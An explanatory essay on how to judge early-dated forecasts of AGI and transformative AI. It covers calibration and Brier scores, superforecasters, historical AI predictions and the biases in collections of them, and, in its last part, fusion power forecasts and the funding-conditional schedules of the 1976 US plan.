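# Early dates and overconfidence in short-horizon forecasts of transformative AI

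## What a dated forecast says, and what makes it overconfident

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would compare with that of the industrial revolution. Researchers have named dates for one or the other since the 1950s. Many of the best-known dates passed without either arriving, but in the 2020s AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected, and by late 2026 some of them put AGI within a year or two. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date by which anyone can check it, so these horizons are very short. To judge whether such near dates tend to be too early, we first need to know what forecasters commit to when they name a date, which is often less than it seems.

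### What "AGI 2027" leaves out

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, publishes predictions and grades them a year later. Eight of the nine predictions in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describe an observable event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases made by AI agents. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It gives no definition of AGI and no probability.

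The choice of definition can move a forecast date for AGI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report written for RAND, lists eight targets that forecasters use. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. "High-level machine intelligence", a common term in expert surveys, can mean a machine that carries out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

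Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A capability can exist inside one company before anyone else uses it, and people can use it widely before it changes wages or output. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

Even a fairly careful definition of AGI leaves its boundary unclear. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from below, but once the mist starts to thicken, they can't agree on whether they are inside it. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best AI of the time already counted as AGI. By that standard, which is lower than Ord's own, the event predicted by "AGI 2027" had already happened.

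Loose wording makes a forecast hard to grade. The State of AI Report predicted that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion in 2018 to 2019, without major alternatives. It graded this prediction "partial", with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." It later predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but people disagreed about how much they mattered, and the report graded this prediction "partial" too.

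The remedy is to set resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* lists tasks that a single system must be able to do and sets rules for awkward cases. Proof can be a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author settle it by majority vote. The question uses the date when the system was first publicly described, even if the judges only accept it later. These rules don't make the definition correct, but they do mean that two people who disagree about a 2027 forecast are disagreeing about the same thing.

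The need for checkable criteria narrows what such sites can forecast. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, since a narrower milestone is easier to reach.

Even when the milestone is defined, a date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. "AGI 2027" might come from someone who puts it at 95%, or from someone who thinks 2027 is slightly more likely than any other year. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* under the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They thought a lesser milestone, AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers, was likely to come in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed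 development by much. A reader who saw only the headline could easily come away nearly certain that AGI would arrive in 2027.

The choice of verb can also mislead. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord lists common mistakes, including forecasting when AI *could* arrive instead of when it *will*. A "could" date is at the early end of what the speaker finds possible, but listeners tend to hear it as the date the speaker expects.

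### A forecast as a spread over years

A fuller forecast divides 100% probability among the years in which the event might happen, leaving some for much later dates. For example, a forecaster might give a technology a 10% chance of arriving in the coming year, 18% in year two, 15% in year three, 12% in year four and 45% after that.

The most likely single year, called the mode or modal year, is year two. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The cumulative probability is 10% by the end of year one, 28% by the end of year two, 43% by the end of year three and 55% by the end of year four, so the median falls a little over halfway through year four. The same person can therefore truthfully tell one journalist that year two is the most likely year and another that the chance of arrival doesn't reach 50% until year four. This person also thinks it 90% likely that the event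 won't happen in the coming year.

The mode comes before the median here because the distribution has a long tail of late dates: nothing can arrive before today, but it can take decades longer than planned. Real forecasts of AI have the same shape. Ord reproduces one from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026, its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median was 2030. The 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. This forecast is very wide, even though Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. Ord's own, for a differently defined transformative AI, is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

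Reducing such a spread to a single year loses most of the information in it. Forecasters may mean that year as a median, but Ord writes for Forethought that most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

*AI 2027* had this problem. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team saw the scenario's year as one of the most likely, or close to it, but that Kokotajlo's median was already later by the time of publication. In January 2026 the group published a correction, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which said that several newspapers had compared different kinds of estimate. The *Washington Post*, for example, had compared the old modal year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median, 2030. This made his forecast appear to have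 moved by three years, when his median had moved by two, from 2028 to 2030.

### Three faults that people run together

Critics who call an AI forecast overconfident may mean that its date is too early, that its range of dates is too narrow, or that it gives too much probability to the next year or so. A forecast can have one of these faults without the others.

If the arrivals of a hundred technologies follow the worked example above, 10 arrive in year one, 18 in year two, 15 in year three, 12 in year four and 45 later. Three forecasters, Anna, Boris and Clara, each apply one spread to all hundred.

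| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Later | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 10% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 45% | year 4 |
| Anna | 10% | 41% | 2% | 2% | 45% | year 2 |
| Boris | 2% | 8% | 30% | 50% | 10% | year 4 |
| Clara | 30% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 45% | year 4 |

Anna has an early bias. She expects half the technologies to arrive within two years, but only 28 do. Her figure for the coming year is still exactly right, and her 80% range is as wide as it should be, starting at the end of year one and extending far into the tail.

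Boris's median is right to within a few months, but his figure for the coming year is too low. He is overconfident because his 80% range is too narrow. It covers only years three and four, when 27 of the hundred technologies arrive. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found something similar when he asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI. On one question, at most half the readers' ranges could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be (Carlini 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*).

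Clara's median is also right, and her range is, if anything, too wide. But she gives the coming year three times the probability it should have. You would miss this error if you graded only her medians, but someone who acted on her one-year forecasts would prepare for thirty arrivals when only ten occurred.

Strictly, overconfidence means probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, so Clara's 30% is too high without being overconfident. If she had said 95%, it would have been both. The three faults also can't be separated at that level, because someone who is 95% sure of arrival within a year has put the median and nearly the whole range inside that year. People probably confuse the faults so often because the forecasts that attract attention are the near-certain ones, which show all three when they fail. Someone who gives 1% to things that happen one time in ten is also overconfident,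 in this case that they will not happen.

Each fault can be checked separately. To check for early bias, a grader counts how many events arrive before the forecaster's median, which should be about half. To check the width of the stated ranges, the grader counts how many events fall inside them. To check the near term, the grader compares the one-year probabilities with what happened that year. The check for early bias takes some patience, because after four years 45 of the hundred technologies still have not arrived, and a grader who looked only at the 55 that had would conclude that even a perfect forecaster's dates were too late.

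### Calibration and the Brier score

All these checks ask about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Here are ten invented forecasts, grouped by the probability the forecaster stated:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Squared gaps, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
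| 90% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 20%. Only three of the five events forecast at 90% happened, which looks like overconfidence, but five cases are too few to prove it. A forecaster who was well calibrated at 90% would still do this badly about one time in twelve.

The last column is used to calculate the Brier score, the most common grade for forecasts of this sort. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the form given in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. Lower scores are better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 1 for being completely certain and wrong every time. The ten forecasts above score (1.65 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.245.

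That is a poor result. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four of the ten events happened, so saying 40% every time would have scored 0.24, slightly better than the forecaster, who did know something about which events were likelier. The two misses at 90% cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. With the same knowledge, but saying 60% instead of 90%, the forecaster would have scored 0.20.

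The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a grade that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", meaning announcing something other than what they believed. Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The log score, an alternative, also cannot be improved by hedging, and it penalizes false certainty more heavily. Brier added up the gaps for both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. His ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale.

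Brier also tabulated a longer run of 85 forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 40% of the time when the stated chance was 60–79%. The stated chances were too high in most of the other groups as well. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but needed to lower the numbers, so Brier advised adjusting the scale. This was practical because the forecaster had 85 results to adjust it by, whereas people who forecast AGI have no such results.

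### Superforecasters

Some people do keep good scores over hundreds of questions. They are called superforecasters, a name that comes from a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes how five teams and a control group gave probabilities on mostly geopolitical questions. The sponsors graded them by Brier score. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the questions ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

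The project recruited between 2,200 and 3,900 volunteer forecasters, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. After each year the organisers grouped the top performers, the superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that for two years running the superforecasters did not fall back toward the average, even though a group selected partly by luck would be expected to. This is the best reason to think the selection picked up skill.

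Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) objects to the idea that Tetlock discovered a distinct kind of person when he named the best sixty of about 2,800 entrants "superforecasters", because some 2% of forecasters will always be in the top 2%. An average of forecasts can also be underconfident even when the individual forecasts are not. The same review mentions that the project averaged the superforecasters' answers and then moved the result slightly toward 0 or 1, on the grounds that sixty separate people had each been that confident.

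The tournament tested superforecasters on well-specified questions with short horizons. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on such questions may not carry over to a distant, ill-defined event like AGI, about which superforecasters usually lack technical knowledge. AI researchers have that knowledge but usually lack a forecasting record. Because no AGI forecast has resolved yet, Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much to weight each group.

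## Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI, 1950 to 2012

The best-known failed forecasts of human-level AI come from the field's founders. Critics of short-horizon forecasts often quote these predictions, sometimes inaccurately, so this section starts with what the founders said and which deadlines they set.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written it with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage.

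Simon set no deadline for this, but he did set ten-year deadlines for narrower feats. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites his predictions that a computer would be world chess champion and that a computer would write music that critics valued. Four decades later, in an email about the chess prediction, Simon (1998) counted four predictions and wrote that they had nothing to do with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

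Simon's most quoted line is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. But Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines can do all of them. He was cautious about who would do which job, but he still predicted that machines would be able to do any of them, and that prediction failed.

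The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems of science. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years. The 1965 forecast is unusual because it includes a probability, if only a vague one. Since that probability could have been only slightly above 50%, the forecast's failure is poor evidence that Good was overconfident.

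Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was firmer, saying he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s.

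A more extreme deadline is also attributed to Minsky, probably wrongly. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years", so by 1978 at the latest. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as fit to explore the Moon alone when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser couldn't establish what Minsky did believe in 1970. Minsky later said that he had expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred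 years", but the earliest record of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. The *Life* quotation is too unreliable to count as a failed forecast of his.

The founders of AI had reasons for their optimism. Some thought chess contained the essence of human thought, so writing a program that played it well would solve most of the problem. A computer later became the best player in the world, but general intelligence did not follow. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examine the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The organisers had long records of turning complicated problems into working models. Computers already did mathematics that only highly trained people could do, and nobody yet knew that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude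 that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, although they fault it for admitting too little uncertainty.

Not everyone in the field shared the founders' dates. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1961 that computers worked very differently from brains and that tasks such as translation might require a new type of machine. Most early researchers published no date. In the first known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Simon and Minsky were at the early end of this range, which is partly why people remember them.

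### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter systematically searched the literature for AI predictions on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

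The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave with 50% likelihood, and the median year from a group of experts. If a forecaster mentioned only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

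These choices affect the results. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out on its page *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that Armstrong's method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results that the collectors had entered as single predictions, repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, and some entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, bringing the final total to 65.

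The predicted dates vary widely. Even without those beyond 2100, their standard deviation is 26 years, and gaps of fifty years between two forecasts are common. Most of the forecasts must therefore be far off, whenever AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this from research on expert judgement, which finds that experts do well with quick feedback and badly without any, because forecasters of human-level AI get almost no feedback. Many forecasters also calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and took that as the date for AI, without showing that better hardware would be enough.

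Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One proposed explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to be checked during the forecaster's career. Sarma and colleagues call the pattern "moving horizon" bias and note that the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose middle estimate was 2047, still fits it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds only weak evidence of a cluster at around 20 years and little evidence that bias is the cause.

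Even if the habit is real, the dates aren't necessarily too early. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 1960 pointed to 1980 and was badly wrong, but the same prediction made in 2010 pointed to 2030, which was also Kokotajlo's median in early 2026. Giving the same answer every time would suggest that forecasters were learning little from events, but that answer would eventually be correct if AI arrived at all.

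The data are also weak evidence about whether forecasters learned over time, because they cover the period so unevenly. Muehlhauser counts only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. The rest are a handful from the field's founders and a large number from the 1990s onward. AI Impacts found almost no relation between the year of a forecast and the delay it predicted (a correlation of 0.13), but most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so opinion had little time to change. The exception is a group of six predictions from before 1980, which all gave delays shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below that median, all six would do so only one time in 64.

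### Forecasts and the forecaster's lifespan

According to another popular theory, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Maes, who looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted when people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year in which that person would turn seventy. The years matched, but nobody kept the data.

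If everyone expected to live to 80, a thirty-year-old who followed the law would predict AI in fifty years, and a sixty-year-old would predict it in twenty. Each extra year of age would shorten the predicted delay by a year, so the correlation between age and delay would be close to −1. In the cleaned data it is −0.017, which means that age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted delays. Even a looser habit of choosing some date within one's own lifetime should make older people predict shorter delays, and the data show no sign of this.

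Armstrong and Sotala reached the same conclusion by another method. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts suggests that the Maes-Garreau law may still hold for the predictions Maes collected, which were about copying a mind, because that might save the forecaster's life directly and human-level AI might not. For AI, the result is some evidence that wishful thinking doesn't drive the predicted dates.

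### The misread column

The 2012 paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, is based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The data did record how each person had arrived at a date, using eight labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The paper reported 62 predictions from experts and 33 from non-experts, and exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority". Kaj Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have misread the label.

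"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert offered a hunch without giving reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. An expert who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good all had entries in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. With groups this mixed, it is not surprising that they gave similar dates. The count of 34 predictions in the 16-to-25-year range is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how the groups were divided.

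AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong used those groups for a new count, which Grace published. The count covers predicted dates 10 to 25 years ahead, a wider window than in the original paper. The last column gives the group sizes that the percentages imply.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Approximate number of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
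| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

The groups are very small, although their shares differ widely. The 13% for "others" is a single prediction. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers held the same views, samples of this size would still produce a gap as large as the one between 54% and 27% about one time in six. The median dates show the same pattern as the shares. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives medians of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2031 for futurists, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else, though there are only six futurists and six "others".

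Armstrong and colleagues repeated the faulty claim in 2014, before anyone had explained the mistake. Sarma and colleagues still quote it in their 2026 review, after it was corrected, writing that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", as a reason to doubt how well anyone can forecast AGI. The review also cites a different page by AI Impacts, which published Grace's correction. The corrected data do not show that experts forecast AI no better than anyone else, but there is still no evidence that experts forecast it well.

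### How optimists come to dominate the record

AGI researchers may name earlier dates because they know more or, as AI Impacts suggests, because people choose their field partly by how promising they think it is. Among students who know equally little about AI but differ in temperament, those who happen to think human-level AI is near are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic of these are more likely to work on AGI. The students may all learn the same facts later, but if some of the early optimism persists, the researchers' dates will be earlier than the facts justify.

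The differences between groups matter because the hopeful groups do most of the forecasting. Of 41 statements since 2000 in the cleaned data, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at these researchers. AI Impacts takes the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

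Optimists also have more reason to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several mechanisms. Someone who expects AI in ten years has something urgent to say, and a publisher will find it more interesting than a forecast of a hundred years. (The heads of AI companies also have commercial motives.) People also tend to announce views that they think others don't hold, although this favours very late dates as well as very early ones. Late forecasts may also go unrecorded. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a collector of predictions will record their dates, but those who expect it later will leave it out.

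Collectors can add to the bias toward earlier dates by leaving out skeptical answers. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's prediction that this wouldn't happen. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors had entered only the "within 70 years" answers.

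The predictions in a collection also depend on where the collector looks. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions in the cleaned data come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had close ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. *Timelines to transformative AI*, a later collection of forecasts, had a similar problem. Its compiler started from a list of well-known people, suspected that the results leaned toward short timelines, and sought out the economist Robin Hanson's views to balance them.

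Surveys should suffer less from these effects because they also reach people who would never write a book about AI. AI Impacts compared surveys with the dataset's statements from similar groups of people. The median date for AI researchers was 2062 in interviews and 2051 in statements. For AGI researchers, it was 2031 in interviews and 2033 in statements. Of seven surveys, about half gave later dates than comparable statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts estimates the overall effect of publication at less than a decade.

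There is good reason, then, to think that published dates are earlier than the average opinion of informed people, but they may not be too early. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could also explain the gaps between groups. Optimism would be a reason to move the early groups' dates later, whereas expertise would be a reason to give those dates more weight. If AGI arrives around 2030, the AGI researchers and futurists will have been closest, and adding two decades to their dates to correct for optimism will have made them less accurate.

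### Why only early dates have failed so far

By 2012, the deadlines of 15 of the 95 predictions had passed, and all 15 predictions were too early. This was inevitable, because human-level AI did not yet exist. Predictions that were too late could not be identified until it did, so the 15 misses alone do not show a bias toward early dates.

In a hypothetical example, five people in 2000 each give a median date for the arrival of a technology that has still not arrived by the end of 2026.

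| Date named in 2000 | Status at the end of 2026 | If it arrives in 2030 | If it arrives in 2050 | If it arrives in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Failed | 10 years too early | 30 years too early | 80 years too early |
| 2032 | Open | 2 years too late | 18 years too early | 68 years too early |
| 2045 | Open | 15 years too late | 5 years too early | 55 years too early |
| 2060 | Open | 30 years too late | 10 years too late | 40 years too early |
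| 2090 | Open | 60 years too late | 40 years too late | 10 years too early |
| **Too early : too late** | **1 : 0** | **1 : 4** | **3 : 2** | **5 : 0** |

At the end of 2026, a list of failed forecasts contains only one of the five, and it was too early. The list is the same whether the five people as a group were too pessimistic (if AI arrives in 2030), about right (2050) or far too optimistic (2100). Any collection of failed AI predictions is a list of this kind. Counting only the technologies that have already arrived is the opposite mistake.

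Failed forecasts are best counted as a share of all the forecasts, including those still open. Once more than half of a group's dates have passed without AGI, most of the group was too early, no matter when AGI arrives. The 95 predictions had not reached that point by the end of 2026. Armstrong puts their median date at 2030, and AI Impacts puts the median for the cleaned data at 2037. If AGI arrives in 2028, at least half of the forecasts in this collection will have been too late, even though it is often cited as a record of premature optimism.

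The founders do fail this test. All six predictions from before 1980 gave delays of less than 30 years, and those dates have all passed. But these are the forecasts that people chose to publish and later collectors found. The 1972 survey is a fairer sample of what the field believed, and its result is much less lopsided. Just under three in five respondents answered 50 years or less, and those dates had passed by 2022. If human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, the rest will have been right that it would take more than 50 years.

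Even a complete count would be limited evidence that experts habitually name early dates, because these forecasts all concern a single event and come from people who read one another's work and shared many assumptions. If building human-level AI is harder than it looked in 1960, that one fact made all the early forecasts wrong, so six failures are much weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. Showing such a habit would require forecasts of many different events, including some that have happened. Forecasts of smaller AI milestones, many of which can already be graded, have been too early in some cases and too late in others.

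## Fusion and solar power: forecasts wrong in opposite directions

If people who forecast new technologies habitually name dates that are too early, they should do so outside AI as well. Fusion power looks like good evidence of this. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Physicists have been promising fusion power stations for decades, but none was selling electricity by the end of 2026. Solar power is harder to reconcile with the pattern, because its costs fell faster than experts predicted.

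### Fusion dates since the 1950s

According to an old joke, fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, gives a more exact version, based on sixty years in plasma physics. When the research programs were ten years old, a reactor was said to be ten years away. At twenty years it was twenty years away, and at thirty it was thirty. If the programs started in 1955, the promised dates were 1975, 1995 and 2015, so the date moved two decades later with each decade of research. This is one veteran's memory of many briefings, rounded to make a point. But all three dates have passed without fusion power, so the promises were too early.

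Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimate how many years away fusion is. They conclude that the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away is wrong, because the estimates have changed. The table gives their figures for four dates, counting back from 2022, and the arrival year each figure implies.

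| Year | Fusion said to be | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years away | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years away | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years away | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years away | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues think progress is speeding up, but the last column suggests something more modest. The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by about ten in the second. It then stayed the same for ten years, as it would for any project that was on schedule.

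The data are also rough. At least eleven of the 45 publications just repeat the joke, and the review takes the number in the joke as the publication's own estimate. A 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away went in as an estimate of fifty years. The four waits in the table seem to come from a curve fitted to the estimates for a first plant that supplies the grid, and straight-line trends through the data are not statistically significant. Shutaro Takeda, the lead author, is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*

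Some of the dates estimated in the review have already passed. A 2005 history of the US program gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article described commercial fusion electricity as "probably still 10 years away". Both were too early. A 1989 committee was more careful, putting large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the very earliest and probably in 2030 or later, which could still be right.

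Fusion companies tend to name earlier dates than the 2040 in the table. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry report in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s, and the market-research firm IDTechEx says many leading start-ups aim to supply the grid by 2035. By contrast, Griffiths, Pearson and colleagues point out in *The commercialisation of fusion for the energy market* that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, did not consider fusion a future energy source at all in its main annual outlook.

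### Five schedules and one missing budget

The 1998 date for a US demonstration reactor was conditional, though it is often treated as another broken promise. Because the planners did not control their budget, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) contains five schedules, called Logics. Each ends with a reactor that would demonstrate safe, reliable and economically competitive power. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until that reactor starts operating.

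| Schedule | Pace of funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | None given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

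Logic II would have saved no money overall, but its annual costs were lower. It called for $403 million in 1982, compared with $755 million for Logic III.

Logic III, the reference case, also depended on more than money. It required four machines in sequence: a test reactor in 1981, a larger one in the mid-1980s, an experimental plant making net electricity in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. In 1979 the planners would rate the physics and engineering results so far as good, fair or poor. The date for the demonstration reactor was 1995 under optimistic assumptions about those results and 2005 under pessimistic ones. If the results were poor, the planners would reconsider in 1982, and the reactor would have no date.

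Logic III never received the money it needed. By the mid-1980s, the energy crisis that had prompted the plan seemed less urgent. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, had already warned lawmakers not to look to fusion to solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979).

We therefore cannot say whether the planners were wrong about 1998. Their forecast assumed a budget that they never received. Forecasting tournaments usually cancel a conditional question like this if the condition fails, so that nobody gains or loses points. The absence of a reactor also fits Logic I, under which the planners thought a practical fusion system might never be built.

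Repeating the date without the funding condition is an error. Suppose an observer in 1976 gave Logic III funding a 20% chance, and gave the reactor a 50% chance of running by 1998 with that funding and a 2% chance with less money. The overall probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%. Even an observer who found the plan quite credible should have told the public that fusion by 1998 was unlikely.

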